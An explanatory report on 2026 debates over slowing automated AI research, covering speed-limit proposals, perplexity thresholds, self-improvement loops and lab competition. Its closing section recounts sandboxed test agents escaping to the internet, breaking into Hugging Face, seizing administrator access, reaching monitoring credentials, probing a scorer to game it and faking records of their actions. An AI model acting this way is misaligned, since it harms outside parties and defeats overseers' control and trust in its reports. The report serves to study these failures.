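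The wait would delay research by less than its full length, because people could keep working with the older model. If the new model would let them work twice as fast, they would spend the 60-day wait on work that would take 30 days with the new model, so they would lose 30 days. If it would make them ten times as fast, they would lose 54 days. The limit therefore slows ordinary improvement only modestly and slows explosive improvement more.

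Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety nonprofit CivAI, thinks the proposal is too weak. He said nothing in it would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today", according to Common Dreams. The rule would also be hard to apply, because someone must decide which models count as much more capable. Anthropic's version of the wait exempts safety research, but a program that finds errors in training code would help with both safety and capability.

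The second and fifth principles work only if someone can tell how dangerous a model is. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can do this reliably, and that companies might continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, by contrast fears the official with the power to shut AI down more than he fears the AI. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complains that Amodei has plans for aligning models but none for aligning regulators, and that the largest companies, which can afford large legal teams, would end up writing the rules.

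### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

On the same day as Part 2, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement in which OpenAI proposes limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough.

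OpenAI's reason is that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was vastly beyond their understanding. A patient may trust a surgeon completely and still be unable to judge any of the surgeon's decisions. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as writing that society will soon have to decide "how much smarter than people we are comfortable with AI becoming".

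The statement also rejects "a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner". OpenAI wants many companies to succeed, partly to prevent a concentration of power. It still expects countries to compete over AI for their security, so it does not rule out a race that one country wins.

#### How perplexity works

OpenAI wants to set its thresholds mainly by "perplexity", which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model works through a text in small pieces called tokens, each a short word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. Researchers measure perplexity as follows:

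1. They take text that the model did not see in training.
2. For each token, they note the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that really came next, and compute −ln *p*. The result is 0 if the model was certain and correct, and it grows as *p* shrinks.
3. They average the results over all the tokens. The average is the "log-perplexity".
4. They raise the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of that average to get the perplexity.

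A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens every time. Lower scores are better.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave log-perplexities for the company's models. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. Developers now monitor models largely by reading their written reasoning, and he wants them to agree on a first limit that none will cross until they can monitor models better.

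Such a measure would apply no matter how much of the research AI had done. It would also be a better guide to a model's ability than the computing power used to build it, because improved methods keep producing more capable models with the same computing power.

#### What the measure misses

Perplexity covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki admits that it doesn't capture step-by-step reasoning, which has drastically increased what models can do. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress between them, and a company could stay under it by focusing on later stages of training.

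Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, each with a total −ln *p* of 12. If one model divides the sentence into 12 tokens and the other into 16, the first scores 1.0 and the second 0.75. Researchers could fix this by dividing by the length of the text instead, but they would still need to use the same text. OpenAI reports scores on its own private code, which outsiders can't check. It did let Microsoft use this code, and Microsoft reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the score of the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. These two scores are comparable because both companies divide text into tokens in the same way.

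No one knows the lowest possible score either. Some text is unpredictable even in principle, so no model can reach 0. Pachocki expects that as models approach the minimum, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. Regulators would then need the most precision when setting limits near the minimum, which is also the part of the scale they understand least.

The statement proposes a measure but, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. It relies on agreement among companies and gives governments no specific role. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested a cap on how much AI capability could grow each year, and an international authority with the power to inspect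 the largest projects.

### Beating China

The American government has mostly argued for speed. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes a race for global dominance that the United States and its allies must win, because whoever has the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. If that is right, a slowdown that applies only to American companies helps China. The government called Amodei's September proposal a hoax, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and later that month President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

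The government has a serious argument that a state with much better AI than its rivals might be able to break into their networks or disable their weapons, and that a democracy that came second might never recover. Amodei shares this fear, but he would protect the American lead by means other than speed, such as restricting China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and preventing the theft of models.

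This would be hard, judging by his own numbers. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he wants to gain an extra year or two for safety. If American companies alone slowed down by that much, they would lose their lead. So chip restrictions would have to widen the lead considerably, or China would have to slow down too. But the restrictions might make a Chinese slowdown less likely, since Beijing would be making an agreement with a government that was trying to hold back Chinese industry.

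Winning the race protects a country only if it can control what it has built. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in late 2026 that people could lose control of AI that was "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to Common Dreams, and questioned the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable.

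Wang asked the industry to depart from its "default path" without saying that Meta would slow down. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed the omission and proposed that companies immediately stop training new frontier models while the United States negotiates a deal with China.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for dangerous models. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). No law required the change, and the new text was public. Keeping the old promise could have hurt the company badly, and Anthropic removed it for the situation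 where a race is closest.

But Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later said the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Outsiders could see that the model was not on sale. Anthropic kept selling its other models, and an unauthorized group gained access to Mythos on the day the company announced it in April.

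In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that a badly designed system could make things worse. The signatures were voluntary and public, but they required little of the companies. The letter asked for the ability to slow down later without committing anyone to use it, and it delayed no releases.

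OpenAI chose to slow down in August, though only after the Hugging Face attack, an embarrassing failure. It reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it stopped one kind of training, which prepares models for release, for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. The pause delayed its work somewhat, but outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's account of it. On September 3 the company began to release GPT-6 Astra.

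Later that month an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it says it did "at a real competitive cost". Reuters reported that the company also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, a setback visible from outside. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out soon afterward, on November 17. OpenAI complains that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards.

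Governments acted in September too. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on September 25 a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular discussion that it called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *The Express Tribune*. Both countries joined voluntarily, and neither agreed to slow down or to let the other inspect its laboratories. The channel required almost nothing of them and did not delay any model, but it could help keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack.

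Four days later Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, the Associated Press reported. Auditors could eventually verify some of the companies' other promises, and would cost far less than a pause. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, and Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model the day after signing it.

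#### Anthropic's six weeks and fourteen days

In Part 2, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and began moving more than 100 others. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

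The six-week delay was voluntary and probably hurt Anthropic's competitive position, since it would halve the company's lead over a rival three months behind. The delay was hard to verify because nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date. As supporting evidence, Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its S-1, the document that a company files before selling shares to the public, where false statements carry legal penalties. But Mowshowitz points out that the S-1 also says the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

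Customers noticed little of the delay, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before Part 2, while Google kept adding Gemini 4 models. Investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss either. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of Part 2, although index funds had to buy them that day regardless.

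Anthropic is also trying a shorter version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model to make future ones more capable, though it may use the model for safety and security research. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the period may get longer. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* describes the gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 he recommends as a sign of pressure from investors.

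Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström estimates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that a 14-day wait for each new generation of Claude would delay AI that nobody can stop by only 84 days. He assumes that such AI is six generations away and that all progress halts during each wait. On the same assumptions, the proposed law would gain between 360 and 540 days, which is close to the lower end of the "year or two" that Amodei wants. Both estimates are too high if research continues with older models.

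The best outside evidence about Anthropic comes from METR, whose staff worked inside the company from August 12 to October 29. They reported that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI use probably accounted for around 80% of the extra speed. This supports Amodei's reason for wanting a speed limit. However, before the report was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and it has not said that anyone outside the company will check whether it observes the 14 days.

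### Whether to stop alone, together or not at all

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, former Treasury official Connor Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. He also sees a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that somebody will eventually invent whatever is possible. The companies' conduct in 2026 mostly fits his account. They paused briefly on their own, usually while their products were still selling, and asked that any longer pause apply to everyone.

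Häggström rejects the comparison. He argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do. He supports a proposal called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"). A company that gave up billions of dollars because it thought its product too dangerous would give governments much stronger evidence of danger than any essay could, though rivals might overtake it. The case for stopping alone depends largely on how many other companies and governments would respond, which is a guess.

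People who want a ban ask why companies should merely slow the development of something that could kill everyone. Amodei opposes a pause because of AI's benefits, his belief that companies can build it safely, and his fear of authoritarian states. Only that fear would disappear if every country joined the pause. Mowshowitz wants him to say plainly whether he would support a pause that included everyone. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but he has not said what evidence would change his mind. If the argument that a superhuman system could not be contained is right, slowing the race would not prevent someone from eventually building one.

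Other critics suspect that the companies are protecting their profits. Tech Trenches observes that Anthropic repeatedly issued warnings in 2026 near product launches and fundraising. It also argues that testing, evaluators and waiting periods would burden a small company trying to reach the frontier much more than one that had just raised a large sum on the stock market. The timing is weak evidence, because a company that releases something every few weeks will publish almost any warning near a release. The second point is stronger, though a law can favor large companies and still make AI safer.

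Anthropic's lobbying is harder to explain away. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that Congress should not override state laws unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as the company's own proposals. In October, Politico reported that the company was promoting a much weaker draft bill. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic then said it would revise the part about state law.

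Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, calls Part 2 "a very good essay" but predicts Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws. Amodei has said he will make passing his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests that someone write the bill Amodei describes, so that Anthropic would have to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

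## Whether one developer could gain an overwhelming lead

The leading American developers are a few months apart, and so far a lead of that size has not let any of them dominate the rest. Such a lead could become overwhelming if AI sped up AI research and rivals could not copy the gains in time. If every company sped up at the same time and by the same amount, none would pull away.

### What a four-month lead is worth

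Suppose that capability, on some scale, doubles every four months, and that one company is four months ahead of its nearest rival, so its systems score twice as high. Then the company's AI speeds up its research so much that its capability doubles every two weeks. Four months later, the leader's score has doubled almost nine times, while the rival, still at the old pace, has doubled its score once, so the leader's score is about 400 times as high as the rival's.

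The starting pace is realistic. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated that METR's "time horizon", the length of task a system completes about half the time, was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. The two-week pace is only an illustration, and nobody has observed anything like it.

The result depends heavily on the rival staying slow. If the rival learned the leader's methods and matched its pace after one month, the leader would stay about 8 times ahead instead of reaching 400 times.

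A factor of 400 also means different things on different scales. If the scale measured task length and the rival's system could handle jobs that take a person 16 hours, the leader's could handle jobs that take a person about three working years. If the scale measured efficiency, the leader could run 400 AI workers on the chips that the rival needed for one. Neither figure shows that the leader could disable the rival's weapons or take its customers.

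### When research speeds itself up

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a report from the research nonprofit Forethought, describe three loops through which AI could speed up its own progress: improving AI software, improving chip technology, and helping to produce more chips. The software loop matters most for one company's lead, because the company can run it inside its own data centers and use each improvement almost at once. The chip loops depend on factories and suppliers that the company doesn't own, and new factories take years to build.

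Software efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power, its software efficiency has doubled. Researchers use *r* for the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles.

Once AI does all the research, doubling efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research, which raises efficiency further. One doubling of research effort brings *r* doublings of efficiency. Those bring *r* further doublings of effort, which bring *r* × *r* doublings of efficiency, and so on. Successive rounds bring 1.5, 2.25 and about 3.4 doublings if *r* is 1.5, but 0.7, 0.49 and 0.34 if *r* is 0.7. If each round takes the same time, progress accelerates when *r* is greater than 1, holds steady when it is exactly 1, and slows when it is less than 1.

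Good's intelligence explosion would therefore happen only if *r* stayed above 1, but in many fields research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Chip designers, crop scientists and drug companies have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress.

More than 20 researchers, including deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, assessed the evidence in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026). The paper cites estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three areas of AI research and found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times as fast within about a year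 and a half.

The AI workforce behind such a speedup could be very large. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI can do research at an expert level, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, if AI still costs about as much to run as it does now. Such companies now employ thousands. Even at the current pace of efficiency gains, this AI workforce would grow 100-fold over months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

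### Chips, experiments and slow steps

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of models, and most of the rest for experiments. If useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest models, a million AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips, and Chan and colleagues accept that software alone could not then produce an explosion. If small experiments can predict what will work at large scale, the supply of chips would limit progress much less. Existing data don't show which is true.

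Some steps also take a fixed amount of time. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, so a company that trains its models one after another can finish at most four a year, however clever its researchers are. It could avoid this limit by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by finding ways to train faster, but nobody knows how much either approach can help.

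AI will probably also be better at some research tasks than others. Suppose that training a model involves two procedures, each using half the computing power. If AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient but cannot improve the other, the total computing power needed falls only by about half. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", a burst of rapid progress that stalls when the unimproved part accounts for nearly all the computing. The possible gains from some improvements are also limited. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast by using the rest.

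There is also evidence that many past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs much more than small ones. If future improvements follow this pattern, a company could invent much better methods and still need more chips before it gained much from them. Companies with the most chips would benefit first, but the supply of chips would limit how quickly they could increase their lead.

Finally, the loop might accelerate only certain abilities. An AI system can test a change to training code within hours, but it can't find out so quickly whether a drug is safe. A company could therefore be far ahead in programming, mathematics and AI research but only slightly ahead in everything else. A lead only in finding software flaws could still be dangerous.

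### How strong the loop is now

The estimates of *r* describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham, a researcher at METR, and his colleagues ask whether the loop can already sustain itself while people do part of the work. They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains itself only if the product is greater than 1:

1. How much software efficiency grows when research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
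2. How much research effort grows when models become more capable. Nobody has measured this well.
3. How much more capable models become when software efficiency grows. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

The loop would sustain itself only if those 4.5 points roughly doubled research effort, a gain of about 15% per point.

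Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. During that period, Anthropic's engineers went from getting little clear benefit from AI to reporting that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by a little under half, short of the doubling required.

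The engineers probably overestimated their gains, which would make the loop even weaker. The 9% figure, though, is an average over more than a year, and the most recent points may be worth more than the earlier ones. A slightly smarter assistant adds little while people still have to check all its work, but it may add a great deal once they can leave it to work alone for a day. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains have "not yet" reached the threshold but are probably approaching it.

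Fast progress alone wouldn't prove that a developer had started a self-sustaining loop in which AI improves AI. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a "reproduction number" for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. A town can have many flu cases because travelers keep bringing the virus in, even if each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, while a town at the start of an epidemic may have only three cases. Similarly, AI could improve quickly without such a loop because companies keep buying chips, or the loop could start before anyone noticed faster progress.

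### Signs that progress is speeding up

Public measurements help little here. METR has warned that its current set of tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, the level Claude Mythos Preview had reached by May 2026. Since then, the measure could not show whether progress had sped up. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) add in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon would be enough for a company to replace its programmers.

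The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't have this ceiling, but it shows steady growth. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes it, reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, close to the 15 points a year it had found earlier.

The clearest sign of acceleration comes from models that Anthropic had not released. During its eleven weeks of access, METR saw the scores Anthropic gives its models on its own version of Epoch's index. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Three of the models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July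 and October 2026.

Those models change the result considerably. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. Anthropic's estimates had also been lower. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company estimated a speedup of 1.5 or more but did not claim that progress had doubled. Its estimate in the card for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7. All three numbers fall within METR's margin of error, so they don't show that the acceleration itself is growing.

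METR also doubts parts of its own result. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation and had little confidence in this conclusion. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's staff disagreed about some of the evidence.

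Individual productivity gains can also overstate how much AI speeds up a company. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people gave them with little thought. Even if the answers were accurate, the company as a whole was moving only about twice as fast. A researcher who writes code in a twelfth of the time may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

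#### How much of the research AI does

The companies also report how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic says that AI wrote more than 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from a few percent at the start of 2025. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

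Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The share of tasks done by AI also does not measure their importance. If AI fixed a hundred small faults while a person decided what the next model should be, AI would have done nearly all the tasks but not the most important one. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI still speeds up their work mainly as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said METR had concluded that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

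OpenAI said in September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on the company's own measurements. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully.

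Other results from OpenAI point the other way. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 failed some of the company's research debugging problems, which experienced researchers had solved in hours or days. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), interprets OpenAI's scores on real research tasks as flat. An AI system could write most of a company's code and still be unable to solve the problems that hold up its research.

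#### Forecasts after METR's report

The report changed some forecasters' minds quickly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it was historically. Unless companies deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning an AI system that a company would rather have than the world's best team of human researchers working without AI. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all office work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

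Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, gives a date between July and September 2027. Extending employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The main model, restricted to the cases that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

All these dates depend on one heavily redacted report about one company. The model also has a poor record of predicting such speedups. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of one this large by November. The group treats this as a reason to expect faster progress, but it is also a reason to doubt the model.

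thezvi agrees that 2027 is possible but, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Small differences in the rate of acceleration lead to large differences in the date. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, a series that began with a four-month doubling would reach ten doublings in about 26 months. If each took 20% less, it would need about 18.

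### How far apart the developers are

Faster research helps a company pull ahead only if its competitors' research is slower. METR's report covers only Anthropic, but other companies use AI in the same way. OpenAI says it uses AI in practically every part of the company, and Google says its staff use AI in almost all work that involves code or technical design.

How far a developer pulls ahead by speeding up depends on how much its rivals speed up too. Suppose one developer starts three months ahead and makes progress twice as fast as its rivals for a year. It ends the year fifteen months ahead, measured by the rivals' pace. If the rivals also speed up, to 1.7 times their old pace, the leader gains less than four months over the year.

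The public record shows no developer moving far ahead of the others. On September 7, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability. By September 29, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led alone, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon later overtook it. Chan and colleagues also cite a May 2026 estimate that the best open models, whose weights are published, were only four months behind the best closed ones.

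These comparisons may already be out of date when they are made, because they cover only released models. If an open model trails a commercial one by four months, and the commercial model's developer finished it four months before selling it, the open model is eight months behind what that developer has internally. Anthropic held back Mythos for about that long in 2026. But if all the leading companies hold back their best models for a similar time, the order of their public models is still a fair guide to which company is ahead, though it understates their lead over everyone else.

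#### Whether rivals could copy the gains

A lead in software is easier to lose than a lead in factories. A company that discovers a better training method can't stop its researchers from taking jobs elsewhere, and a rival that knows only that the method works can still avoid many failed experiments.

McCandlish said that parts of METR's report were redacted because publishing exactly what was behind the speedup might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Anthropic therefore seems to believe that its rivals lack some of its methods and could use them if they read about them. If so, a leak of even a few paragraphs could help a competitor catch up.

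A rival could catch up even faster by stealing the leader's work. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China would probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model's weights. A thief with the weights would have the same AI researcher as the leader but would still need enough chips to run it, so a leader with far more computing power could stay ahead even after the theft. An AI that was good at security might also help the leader fix vulnerabilities before anyone exploited them.

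A leader that kept its secrets would then have to turn better software into power before rivals caught up. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, especially in cyberspace, where new methods need no factories. Elsewhere, the need to run experiments, obtain materials and maintain supply chains might slow the leader down. A company whose AI designed a superior weapon in a week might need years to build many of them. A four-month lead could therefore be long enough to decide a cyberwar but too short for either navy to add many ships.

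The software loop therefore gives one developer its best chance of an overwhelming lead when AI does nearly all the research, experiments need few extra chips, and rivals notice late. A slower loop, or one that needs new chips at each step, would give rivals more time. Amodei's proposed speed limit would too, as long as they were close enough to use it.

### What would settle the question

Outsiders cannot measure the loop without data that only the companies have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the growth rate of software efficiency inside each company, the division of research spending between people, experiments and AI labor, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. A company could test the loop most directly by giving its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power and comparing their progress. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues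 suggest a cheaper version that uses AI labor in place of extra people. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more they could achieve with twice as many researchers, twice as many chips, or both.

If growth in software efficiency kept speeding up over several generations of models, while a company's staff and computing power stayed the same, the loop would be self-sustaining. If the growth slowed as soon as the supply of new chips did, chips would be the limit.

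To learn whether one company could use such a loop to dominate the rest, independent evaluators would need to score several competitors' unreleased models on the same tests. If the gap between the leader and the others widened from one generation to the next while the others were trying to catch up, that would be strong evidence that an overwhelming lead was possible. A gap that stayed small through a year or two of much faster research would be strong evidence that rivals can copy or match the gains in time.

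## Whether people can keep control of systems more capable than themselves

Nobody can test control over a superintelligence before one exists, so researchers study current systems and ask which findings will carry over. They learn more from failures than from successes. If a company loses track of a weak system, its methods have a real gap, though it may be able to close it. Methods that keep a weak system in check may still have a gap that the system was too weak to find.

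Groups of AI agents are already faster and more numerous than the people who supervise them, so the incidents of 2026 give some evidence about whether people can keep control of systems more capable than themselves.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the agents in sandboxes to keep them off the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work for METR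 and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits.

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Many of these were probably impossible, because the agent could not do what the task required with the flaw it had to use. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. On July 8 an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a service that all the agents shared. Others found it, and within hours more than 50 were posting there. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some were coordinating others by handing out assignments. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, gained administrator-level control of one cluster of machines and copied four private collections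 of code.

OpenAI emphasizes in its report that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get it to pass them on impossible tasks. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 were mainly seeking information about the scorer, and about 30 were mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' work. An AI system made these classifications, and the investigators did not have time to check them closely.

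The agents had already found a way to produce answers the scorer would accept without doing the tasks. They didn't use it because they believed, wrongly, that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. They broke into another company to get around this supposed check.

#### Who noticed, and how it ended

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In May one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. On June 27 an alert led staff to the same kind of activity in an ExploitGym run, and they decided they did not need to stop it. On July 5, after the agents' traffic crashed the shared service, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on July 7, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

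Hugging Face detected the break-in without knowing who was behind it. It shut the agents out on July 13 and announced the attack three days later. OpenAI made the connection only on July 20, after an alert about activity in its own systems.

But the attack was already fading by the time Hugging Face shut the agents out. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect that some unrelated process ended the runs, in which case the attack was stopped partly by luck.

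The trouble inside OpenAI lasted longer. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service. They used that access to get further into OpenAI's research systems and reach login details for its security monitoring tool. The next day, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all use of the research model behind the main attack.

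### Misaligned agents or a badly built test

Some people think these events bear out the pessimists' prediction that a group of AI systems would pursue an aim nobody had given them and ignore limits they recognized. The agents' written reasoning supports this view. Many agents noted that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and one concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the agents that had been on the message board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did.

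The agents also worked on falsifying records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contain faked entries, though the ones the investigators found were small trials. The agents seem to have meant them to fool the scorer rather than people.

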